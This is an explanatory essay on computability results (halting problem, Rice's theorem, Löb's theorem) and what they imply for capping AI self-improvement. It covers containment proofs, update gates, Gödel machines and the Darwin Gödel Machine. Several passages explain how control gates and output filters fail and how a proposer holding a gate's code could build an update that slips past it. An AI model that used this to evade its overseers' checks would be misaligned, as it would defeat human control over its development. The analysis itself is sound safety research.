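# Impossibility theorems about controlling AI, and whether AI self-improvement can still be capped

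## What the theorems are about and what a cap would do

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, which then do even more of that work. A cap is any rule or mechanism meant to limit how fast or how far this goes. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that certain kinds of checking and control are impossible, and many of their proofs build on work Alan Turing published in 1936. Suppose a company has finished training a model and lets it help build the next one. The company wants a cap that will hold even once the model does most of the work. Do the proofs rule out such a cap?

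*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objected that popular summaries had presented an impossibility proof by Alfonseca and colleagues as showing that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. The mathematics supports a narrower claim, and explaining how much narrower requires a few ideas from the theory of computation.

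### Programs as data

A program is text, so another program can take it as input, as compilers and virus scanners do. In *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) made this idea precise for the simple abstract computers now called Turing machines. He wrote each machine's table of rules as a string of letters, then replaced the letters with digits, so that every machine had a number. For example, the number for a four-rule machine that endlessly alternates between printing 0 and 1 has 47 digits and begins 31332531. He then described a single universal machine that can read any machine's description and do whatever that machine would do.

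The same description applies to AI systems. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI agent as a file, such as a trained model's saved weights plus the code that runs them, and any finite file is a long binary number. An agent that proposes a new version of itself is then a program that outputs a program, and an automatic check on the proposal is another program that takes the proposal as input.

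### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine which will happen for any given program and input, and no program can do this correctly in every case.

Suppose someone has written such a program, H. Given the text of a program p and an input x, H always stops after finitely many steps, outputs either "halts" or "runs for ever", and is always right. We can use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of a program p and calls H to find out what p does when given its own text as input. D then loops for ever if H outputs "halts" and stops at once if H outputs "runs for ever".

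When D runs on its own text, it loops for ever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". H is wrong in both cases, so no such H exists.

D is what logicians call a witness: a concrete example, built by a proof, on which a given procedure fails. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no single program can answer it correctly for every input in finite time. (This is the popular version of the argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, Turing's own starting point was a slightly different question, whether a machine goes on printing digits for ever.)

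Turing's machines have unlimited memory and time. This makes the negative result very strong, since a task they cannot do is also beyond any computer that anyone could build. It also makes the question broader than the ones engineers usually face. A real computer with n bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so within that many steps it must either stop or start repeating itself, and a larger computer could in principle find out which. For an ordinary laptop, that number is far too large for this to be of practical help. But whether a program stops within a million steps can be decided by running it for that many steps.

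### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that, like halting, every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable. A property is semantic if it concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written. Outputting the square of the input is a semantic property, but being shorter than a hundred lines is not.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever prints the word "danger". Turing had already proved the one-symbol version, that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it ever prints a given symbol. The quickest proof today uses the halting problem. Given any program p and input x, we can write a new program that runs p on x with the output turned off and then prints "danger". The new program prints the word exactly when p halts on x. A perfect checker for the printed word would therefore let us decide whether any program halts,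 which is impossible. The same argument works if the last line performs some other action instead.

But the question is easy for many programs. A program that has no print instruction and can't call other code will never print "danger". CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, and anyone who reads the code can see everything it will do. For some other programs, even short ones, nobody knows the answer. One such program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, checks whether each is the sum of two primes, and prints "danger" at the first one that isn't. It will print the word only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and the conjecture has been open since 1742.

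If a program will eventually print the word, anyone can confirm this in finite time by running it and watching. But while the program is still running and hasn't printed the word, watching can't settle whether it ever will, however long the wait.

### A gate and its two errors

A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change to an AI system before the change takes effect. A test suite that blocks bad code is a gate, and so is an automated reviewer. A gate can go wrong by accepting a bad change or rejecting a good one.

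| | The change is acceptable | The change is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate accepts** | Correct | False acceptance (a sound gate never does this) |
| **Gate rejects** | False rejection (a complete gate never does this) | Correct |

A gate is sound if it never accepts what it should reject, and complete if it never rejects what it should accept. Moser and colleagues define both properties for a gate that tests for improvement. Let J be the true quality of an agent, p the current agent and q the proposed replacement. The gate is sound if J(q) > J(p) whenever it accepts q, and complete if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p). The same definitions work for other standards, such as harmlessness or staying below some level of ability.

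Moser and colleagues point out that either guarantee is trivial to get alone. A gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Rice's theorem rules out having both when the standard is a semantic property and the gate is a program that must reach a verdict on every possible program.

A one-sided guarantee rules out only one kind of error. Usually it means soundness, which the gate achieves by rejecting some acceptable cases. In the printed-word example, a gate could accept only programs that have no print instruction and call no other code. It would never accept a program that prints "danger", but it would also reject a safe program that prints today's date. A less crude gate accepts an update only if it comes with a formal proof that the update is acceptable, which the gate checks line by line. Moser and colleagues note that this gate always finishes and is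 sound if the proof system is sound, but that when the property being checked is true improvement, it must reject infinitely many good updates. Whether that is tolerable depends on which good updates it rejects, and knowing that there are infinitely many doesn't settle this.

### For every checker, a program

In the halting proof, the program D contains H, the checker it is built to defeat, so defeating a different checker requires a different D.

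Suppose H outputs "halts" for D, but D in fact loops. A programmer can correct this by adding a line to H that makes it output "runs for ever" for D. D still contains the original H, so its behaviour hasn't changed, and the corrected version, H2, is right about D. She can't fix every case this way, because the same recipe applied to H2 produces a new program, D2, on which H2 fails.

So the theorem has the form "for every checker there is a program that defeats it". No single program defeats every checker, because the right answer for any one program is either yes or no. A useless checker that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" must therefore be right about that program. This holds even for the Goldbach program, although nobody knows which of the two checkers is right about it.

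The theorem doesn't tell a company whether a particular update will defeat the gate it has in place. CSER draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The comparison is fair but limited, because Pythagoras' theorem was not chosen to be unprovable, while an AI system that proposes changes to itself might be under pressure to find ones that get past the gate. Moser and colleagues point out that the failing case exists whether or not anyone can find it. A proposer that has the gate's code can build one by following the proof. An argument that a particular gate will fail therefore needs more than the theorem, such as a reason to expect that a person or program will look for the failing case.

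### Degrees of recursive self-improvement

People use "recursive self-improvement" for very different amounts of automation. At the low end, AI writes code and people direct it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, the company's engineers now mostly direct and review.

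With more automation, AI carries out a whole experiment once a person has specified it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model reached a speedup of about 52 times on an internal optimisation test. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The next step is for AI to choose which problems deserve an experiment, which HotHardware describes as the gap that keeps people involved. At the far end, AI builds its successor alone. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes this full form of self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves its own code, design and training, and goes on to the next improvement or the next system without human involvement.

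The newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI but writes the newsletter in his own name, divides the scale into two parts. In "weak recursion" a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for more railways. In "strong recursion" a technology plans and develops its successor autonomously. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at the AI companies and almost none of strong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models now improve on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. He counts even this as weak recursion, because he suspects that people still do much of the specifying. Others doubt that the coding figures mean much. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa took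 them as a sign of helpful technology rather than "a great leap".

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that no AI model could yet develop the next one without people stepping in or following the work. He wrote that models might be able to do so "in the near future".

A cap's effect depends on which degrees of self-improvement it covers. A rule covering only the most extreme forms would not affect today's acceleration, while a rule that also covered the mildest forms would restrict something software engineers do routinely.

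### Four things a cap can limit

A cap can limit the *content* of each update, which is what a gate does. The undecidability results apply most directly to this kind of cap, because what the system will do after a change is a question about its behaviour.

A cap can set a minimum time between generations of models. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable frontier model to improve the next generation, Mynavi News reports, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. Checking whether the period has passed is easy, but deciding what counts as improving the next model is harder. Hyperdimensional observes that research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, can also raise their capabilities.

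A cap can limit the *computing power* that a company uses. Regulators could enforce it by metering chips or operations, without predicting what any program will do. But the cap would miss any computing that isn't metered. A limit on training runs alone, for example, would not cover inference compute, the computing power that finished models use when they run. Much AI research work, from writing software to analysing results, runs on inference compute.

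Finally, a cap can limit the *capability* reached, so that work stops or slows when a system can do some specified thing. Under another of Amodei's proposals, the authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given capability level without meeting the safety and security standards for that level. A system's ability is a semantic property, but its score on a finite test with a time limit is not, since anyone can run the test to the end. A capability cap is therefore only as good as the match between the score and the ability.

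Real proposals combine these. Amodei's waiting period applies only after a large gain in capability, so it requires measuring capability as well as time. A control scheme is a specific, stated arrangement for keeping an AI system within limits, and a theorem about control in general may apply to one part of a scheme but not the rest.

Three questions help in working out what any such theorem means for a cap:

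1. What does it range over? It might cover every possible program, or only programs of some restricted kind, or only agents that reason in a certain way.
2. Which guarantee does it rule out? Losing soundness and completeness together is a much smaller loss than losing soundness.
3. Does a cap need that guarantee?

Rice's theorem applies to every program and rules out a checker that is both sound and complete for a semantic property. Whether a cap needs such a checker depends on the cap. A gate that has to pass every good update and stop every bad one would need it, but a gate that may reject some good updates would not. In most software a false rejection only does harm, but a cap is meant to slow things down, so it can tolerate some false rejections. It can't reject every update, though, because that would be a ban, which a company could impose without a gate.

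## The proof that no program can check every AI for harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. A first version, posted in 2016, contains the same proof, the core of which is a two-line program.

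### What containment means in the proof

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output. The machine is containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. This is more demanding than locking an AI in with no internet connection and no way to move anything.

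Because containment must also let the AI act when it is harmless, switching the machine off doesn't count. Containment requires a check that permits all harmless behavior and blocks all harmful behavior. The paper discusses isolation mostly to point out that an AI cut off from everyone is useless. It also reproduces a list of control methods from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, including "stunting" (running the AI on inferior hardware or data) and tripwires that shut the AI down if it gets too dangerous. The proof is about predicting harm, not about these methods. The journal version introduces it with experts who have an AI in a perfect box and must decide whether to let it out.

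Alfonseca and colleagues split the experts' task into two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans and "false" if it wouldn't. Control(R, D) blocks the run in the first case and allows it in the second. Control is trivial to write given Harm, so the question is whether any program can compute Harm. The researchers reason that such a program would have to simulate the run in isolation, since the check itself must not hurt anyone. But the proof doesn't depend on this, and it rules out every method of computing Harm.

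### The two-line program

The proof reuses the trick from the printed-word example, with harm in place of printing. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program, which the paper calls HaltHarm:

1. Run T on I.
2. Harm humans.

The second line can be any explicit procedure that does harm and finishes in finite time. The first line is harmless, because T only calculates and has no connection to the outside world.

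HaltHarm reaches its second line and does harm if and only if T halts on I. If Harm were right about every program and input, we could use its answer about HaltHarm to determine whether T halts on I. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so Harm can't exist.

The argument so far applies to any program, intelligent or not. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any Turing machine, that its possible inputs include everything a universal machine could run, and that it can perform at least one harmful operation. They conclude that containing such a machine requires solving the harm problem for arbitrary programs.

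I think that's the weakest step in the argument, or at least the one that needs the most help.

A machine that can run any program won't necessarily run whichever one it is given and then do harm. The paper quotes Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, working under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. He could work through T by hand, but he might not hurt anyone when he finished. The reduction applies to one fixed machine only if, for every T and I, some state of the world leads that machine to do harm if and only if T halts on I. A machine that obeys every instruction, including harmful ones, meets this condition, but one that is merely capable of universal computation might not.

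### Recognising a superintelligence

The paper's second result is that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. Displaying superintelligence is a property that some programs have and others lack, so by Rice's theorem no program can determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

Fox (2024) objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend solely on a program's inputs and outputs. He imagines a ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each question. Its answers would be the same, but people would probably judge its intelligence differently. If speed is part of intelligence, Rice's theorem doesn't apply. The two-line trick also fails, because a program that first runs T and then answers brilliantly may be too slow to count as intelligent even if T halts.

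Fox leaves open whether intelligence is decidable until somebody has a better definition of it. He proves that some properties Rice's theorem doesn't cover are undecidable too. He makes a similar point about containment, since a machine could leak a secret by writing it into memory and then erasing it, even if its final output is harmless. But he accepts that harm is undecidable under the definition Alfonseca and colleagues use, which depends only on outputs.

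People learned that computers had overtaken them at chess when the computers won matches, without needing a general test of program code.

### How the public heard about it

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where two of the researchers worked, announced the journal version on 11 January 2021 in a press release titled *Computer Scientists: We Wouldn't Be Able to Control Superintelligent Machines*. The release described such control as "fundamentally impossible", and further down gave the narrower result that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world.

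The press release left out a concession that Alfonseca and colleagues had added since the 2016 preprint. They note that researchers make progress on other undecidable problems by accepting approximate solutions, and that in the best case a harm checker would have an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero. They had also revised the abstract to say that "total containment" is impossible, instead of "such containment".

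One of the researchers, Iyad Rahwan, explained in the release that a containment algorithm might get stuck, and that nobody would then know whether it was still analysing the threat or had already stopped the AI. A gate that simulates a program and waits does have this problem, but a deadline would solve it. If the gate has no verdict by then, the company can treat the program as rejected. The gate then rejects some harmless programs, but it never accepts a program whose simulation it hasn't finished.

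Some of the coverage stayed close to the paper, such as TNW's *Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021), which mentioned the algorithms in its headline. But ScienceAlert wrote that people could "Almost definitely not" control a superintelligence, and that once a system works above its programmers' level, "we can no longer set limits". The reason it gave was that people can't simulate what they can't comprehend. The proof doesn't depend on comprehension, and a student could understand every line of HaltHarm. ScienceAlert later republished the article with a new opening about ChatGPT.

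### The response from Cambridge

CSER replied in February 2021 that the core of the argument was Rice's theorem from 1953, applied to safety. Rice's theorem covers all programs, so if it ruled out making a superintelligence safe, it would also rule out making a calculator safe. Yet engineers routinely predict what their programs will do, and researchers in formal verification, who prove mathematically that code meets its specification, have proved this for an operating system. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but people who want to use an AI system need to check only that system.

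Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this. They point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't lead to a nuclear war, yet people use their phones anyway. They doubt that this practical confidence will extend to a superintelligence. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, as in train scheduling, while a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change must take the state of the world as input.

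CSER answers that engineers could design an AI not to execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary, and a sensible system would choose routines likely to finish and to help. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can build a very capable system that stays within a class of programs people know how to verify, an engineering question that neither the halting problem nor Rice's theorem settles.

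CSER is right about the logic, but some of its reassurance depends on people writing the code. It says that making a program unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That may be true of ordinary software, but nobody writes the weights of a neural network by hand, and AI agents now write and run programs themselves. They normally choose these programs for a purpose, as CSER expected, but nothing guarantees that they always will. CSER also concedes that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

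*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* still draws the stronger conclusion, using Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. CSER's distinction applies here too, because the lack of a general method for predicting programs doesn't make any particular program unpredictable.

### Computers with finite memory

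Another reply is that the halting problem requires unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with 3 bits of memory, for example, has only 8 possible states, numbered 0 to 7. Suppose that at each step it multiplies its number by 3, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 8. It stops if it reaches 5.

Starting from 0, the machine goes to 1, then 4, then 5, and stops. Starting from 2, it goes to 7, 6, 3 and back to 2, then repeats that loop forever, because the same state always leads to the same next state. Running the machine for 8 steps is enough to tell whether it will ever stop, even without understanding its rule. If it is still running after 8 steps, it has passed through nine states, counting the first. Only eight different states exist, so it has repeated one and will never stop. If reaching 5 meant doing harm, the same check would show whether the machine was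 harmful.

For n bits of memory, the check takes at most 2ⁿ steps. For 10 bits, that limit is 1,024 steps. For 80 bits, it is about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would finish in two weeks. For a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, the limit has 301,030 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory has 64 billion bits, and its number of possible states has about 19 billion digits.

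These figures are for a machine that receives no input while it runs. An AI system that talks to people does receive input, so it can return to an earlier state and then do something new. The checker would have to follow every possible input from every state. That is still a finite task, but it only covers what the machine might output. Whether an output harms anyone depends on how the world reacts, and the proof avoids this difficulty by taking a harmful operation as given.

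So for real computers, the absolute impossibility becomes a problem of size. Alfonseca and colleagues make nearly the same concession when they discuss busy beavers, the n-state Turing machines that write the most symbols before halting. No single algorithm can identify them for every n. For any given n some algorithm can, but its complexity has to grow without limit as n increases.

Part of the original argument survives in a finite form. A program can defeat a checker by running the checker on itself and doing the opposite of what it predicts, but only if the program has enough memory and time to run the checker. A checker can therefore be right about every program it examines if it has far more resources than they do, but not if it has fewer. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that checking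 any computer takes a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it, and so on. However, the checker needs only a little over twice the memory, enough for a copy of the machine and a step counter. The larger obstacle is running time, which becomes impractically long. The need for a more powerful checker is a problem for recursive self-improvement, because a new model may well use more computing power than whatever is checking it.

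### Building systems that must halt

Melo and colleagues at the Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica in Brazil accept that no program can check an arbitrary AI. They propose that designers instead start with a few basic operations that provably have some desired property, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. Infinitely many systems could be built this way, and all of them would have the property.

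The paper's main example is halting. One layer of a standard neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops, so any finite stack of layers also stops. Harmlessness is harder to guarantee because two harmless components can be harmful together, and the paper offers no building blocks that would ensure it.

Instead it assumes a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and either approves or disapproves. If a network always halts and its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, someone could run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to every result. For a prompt of 100 characters at 8 bits each, the number of inputs has 241 digits. This method depends on the fixed length. Suppose a program takes any number k, runs T for k steps, and outputs "danger" if T has stopped by then and "fine" if it hasn't. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs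 "danger" would mean solving the halting problem for T.

The easier option is to filter the system's outputs. The judge checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a dummy output that the judge is known to accept. Melo and colleagues note that this makes the system slower and possibly less accurate. The bigger problem is that somebody has to write the judge, and the guarantee is only as good as the judge's definition of harm. Companies already filter outputs with trained classifiers, but these can make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, so nobody has a proof that they block everything they should.

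Loops are a further problem because they may never end. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces an end marker, which it may never do, so developers impose a maximum length. An agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a global counter that stops the whole system after a set number of steps. For a run of N steps with known inputs, a checker can then simulate the entire run using about as much computation as the run itself, which is vastly less than 2ⁿ. However, the system can't finish any task that needs more steps than the limit allows.

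They also suggest a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any possible reward, so the system does best by stopping. This safeguard is much weaker than a counter because it works only if the system pursues the reward its designers specified. Whether a trained system does so is the problem the paper is meant to solve.

Melo and colleagues haven't built any of this for a large neural network. They say their paper makes no empirical contribution and that they intend to apply the method to language models. Some parts of the design, such as step limits and output filters, are already in use, but without the proof that the design also requires.

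### Which caps need a verdict on all future behaviour

Containment requires correctly judging everything a machine will do before it acts, and so would some caps on self-improvement. Suppose a company wants a gate that accepts an update exactly when the new model, and every model it later helps to build, will stay harmless. That gate would have to do what Harm does for the new model and all its successors. The same theorem would also apply to a rule that allowed exactly those models that will never acquire a dangerous ability.

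The theorem doesn't stop a company from rejecting every update it can't verify, but the company may lose useful updates that way. It might lose nearly all of them if Alfonseca and colleagues are right that verification can't handle systems that deal with the whole world, but far fewer if CSER is right that designers can make capable systems easier to verify.

Waiting periods, limits on computing power and limits on test scores don't require predicting what a model will do. The global counter that Melo and colleagues propose is a limit on computing. These caps guarantee less than containment does, since a model can be held back for the full period and do harm the day after. If a regulator extended the wait until somebody had shown the model to be harmless, the company would again need a prediction of the model's behaviour.

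## Proofs of safety for an AI that rewrites itself

The halting problem and Rice's theorem don't rule out proving that a particular program is harmless. A company could therefore require an AI to prove that each change to its own code is good before making it. Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out a design like this in 2003. Ten years later, other researchers found that an AI that must find such proofs has trouble approving even a faster copy of itself.

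### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Utility measures how well the program does over the rest of its life. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system (a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them) can make statements about itself.

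The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the utility function and the machine's own initial code, including the proof searcher. The code can include these axioms without circularity because a program can contain a full description of itself, just as some programs print their own source code.

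The searcher generates candidate replacements for the machine's code and looks for a theorem of this form:

u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the current code and go on searching)

When the searcher proves that switching to new code has higher utility than continuing to search, the machine runs the new code, which may replace everything, including the searcher. The utility of continuing to search accounts for every better rewrite the searcher might find later, so the proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. For this reason Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. The machine doesn't need to calculate either utility. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

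The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. Consistency is not enough for safety, because consistent axioms can still describe the world wrongly, and the machine might then prove that a disastrous rewrite is useful. The utility function also has to count harm properly. Otherwise, a proof that a rewrite raises utility does not show that the rewrite is safe.

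Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove (infinitely many, by the result of Moser and colleagues), and that in some environments it would never prove anything useful. This doesn't trouble him much, because he thinks humans can't do much either when no proof exists that a rewrite is useful. But engineers rarely prove that a change to their software will help. They test it, and most of the later progress on self-rewriting programs came that way.

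### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Anyone who trusts T believes that whatever it proves is true, which in symbols is □φ → φ. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T itself can almost never prove this:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T can also prove the theorem about itself, in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ. For Goldbach's conjecture, the claim about even numbers and primes from the first section, the theorem means that T can prove "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if T can prove the conjecture.

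Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, gives a short proof that T proves φ whenever it proves □φ → φ. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that T doesn't prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. But if T doesn't prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T can't produce a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

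### Why an agent can't approve its equal

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, in a pattern that repeats like tiles on a floor. Löb's theorem obstructs the most straightforward way of building such an agent from formal logic.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule, with the same T, on a faster computer. To approve the successor, the agent needs a proof that everything the successor does will be safe. The attempt goes like this:

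1. The successor will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
2. The agent can therefore prove that if the successor does b, then □(b is safe).
3. It needs to prove that if the successor does b, then b is safe.
4. Getting from line 2 to line 3 takes □(b is safe) → (b is safe).
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T can already prove safe.

This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent could still look for a separate safety proof for each action its successor will take, but it would need to know those actions in advance, and a smarter successor is meant to find actions its predecessor didn't think of. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where much of this work took place, calls this the Vingean principle in *New report* (2015), which summarises a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Under this principle, an agent that could predict its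 successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Reasoning about a smarter successor in general terms is known as Vingean reflection. People do something similar when they are sure that a chess program will beat them but can't name a single move it will make.

A Gödel machine may avoid some of the difficulty because it only has to compare the new code with the old. If a rewrite speeds up the code that interacts with the outside world and leaves the proof searcher unchanged, the old and new versions are equally exposed to any fault in the axioms. A rewrite whose benefit comes from better proofs later is harder to justify, because the machine has to show that acting on those proofs will be good.

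### A chain of three successors

An agent can approve a successor if its own formal system is stronger than the successor's. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ adds to T₀, for every statement φ, the axiom that if T₀ proves φ, then φ is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂. If the agent reasons in T₃ and its successor reasons in T₂, the missing step in line 4 is an axiom of the agent's system.

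| Agent | Reasons in | Can approve a successor that reasons in |
|---|---|---|
| Original | T₃ | T₂ |
| First successor | T₂ | T₁ |
| Second successor | T₁ | T₀ |
| Third successor | T₀ | Nothing as strong as T₀ |

The third successor can still act and make changes whose consequences it can check one by one, but it can't approve a fourth successor that acts on proofs in T₀. Each generation can also prove less than the last, even though it is supposed to be more capable. Starting from T₁₀₀ would allow a hundred successors before the same problem arose.

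Giving the agent an axiom that its own proofs are always right would make its proof system inconsistent. The system would then contain □φ → φ for every φ, including false statements such as 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem it would prove every φ, so the agent could prove any successor safe.

A LessWrong post, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, argues that the problem disappears if the agent believes its logic is sound without having to prove this within the logic. A reply to the post objects that adding this belief to the logic creates a stronger system, which can prove that the original logic is sound but not that it is sound itself. The reply seems right, at least for an agent that acts on the belief, because its successor would need the same belief and the agent would then have to trust the stronger system too.

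Too much trust in a successor also causes problems. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows this with the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, but may leave the job to its successor if it can prove that the button will get pressed. If it fully trusts its successor's proofs, it can argue that the successor will either press the button or prove that it will get pressed later, and conclude that waiting is safe. The successor reasons the same way about the next agent, and nobody ever presses the button.

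### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest workaround is to accept a time limit. If a task will take at most fifty generations, the original agent can start from T₅₀, and each generation can use a weaker system than the one before. Someone has to choose the limit in advance, and nothing is guaranteed after it.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a more flexible version of this idea in a theorem prover, a program that checks formal proofs. They worked in higher-order logic, where a strong assumption lets an outer system trust an inner copy of itself, but the inner copy can't use that assumption again. Their extension allows the reasoning to be repeated. The aim is to verify a system that can replace all of itself, including the replacement mechanism, while always keeping some safety property. The method doesn't provide unlimited trust, and each use relies on the original assumption, which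 somebody has to accept without proof.

Another approach is to replace proof with probability. Paul Christiano and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, looked for a way to assign a probability P to every statement, including statements about P itself. They asked for the following, for any fractions a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

Christiano and colleagues proved that a probability assignment P can be certain of the ranges its own probabilities fall in. For example, if P gives a statement a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, P is also certain that the probability it gives that statement lies in that range.

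This approach handles self-reference by letting P, which assigns probabilities to statements, describe its own values only approximately. Let G be the statement "the probability of G is less than ½". If P(G) were below ½, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is what G states, so P(G) would have to be 1. If P(G) were above ½, P would assign probability 1 to that, and P(G) would have to be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly ½. P can assign probability 1 to P(G) being extremely close to ½, while leaving open whether it is slightly below. The approach therefore gives up exact self-knowledge, and no program can compute P. Even if an AI knew its own probabilities, that alone would not give it good reason to rely on them.

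Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, found a version that a computer could in principle run. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and keeps revising them. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, set so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. As a result, the algorithm gradually comes to trust its own reasoning. For example, it becomes nearly certain that its axioms won't produce a contradiction in any proof up to a certain length, even if that length grows very quickly.

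This is confidence rather than proof. The guarantees mostly describe what happens in the long run, without a useful date by which they hold, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The guarantees would be little help to a company deciding whether to accept a particular update next month.

Stuart Armstrong remarked that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents who reason with probabilities, but he hadn't shown that such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility do keep them. This makes the obstacle look more like a problem with one style of reasoning than a general limit on self-improvement.

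### How testing replaced proof

Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real AI systems would ever base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, and so far none has. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proofs with tests. They did this for a practical reason rather than because of Löb's theorem. They argue that, without restrictive assumptions, it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help, because the effect depends on the underlying model's training. A tool for running tests might help one coding agent and confuse another, and no set of axioms describes a trained model well enough to prove which will happen.

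The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent, a Python program built around a language model. The agent rewrites the code around the model, such as its tools and the steps it follows, while the model itself stays the same. The first version had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds the feature to its code. The system tests the new agent on a small set of coding tasks, and on more if it does well. The new agent joins the archive as long as it runs and can still edit code.

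A Gödel machine accepts only proven improvements, but this system deliberately keeps some versions that are worse than their parents because they may lead to better ones. Its best agent on the SWE-bench benchmark had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

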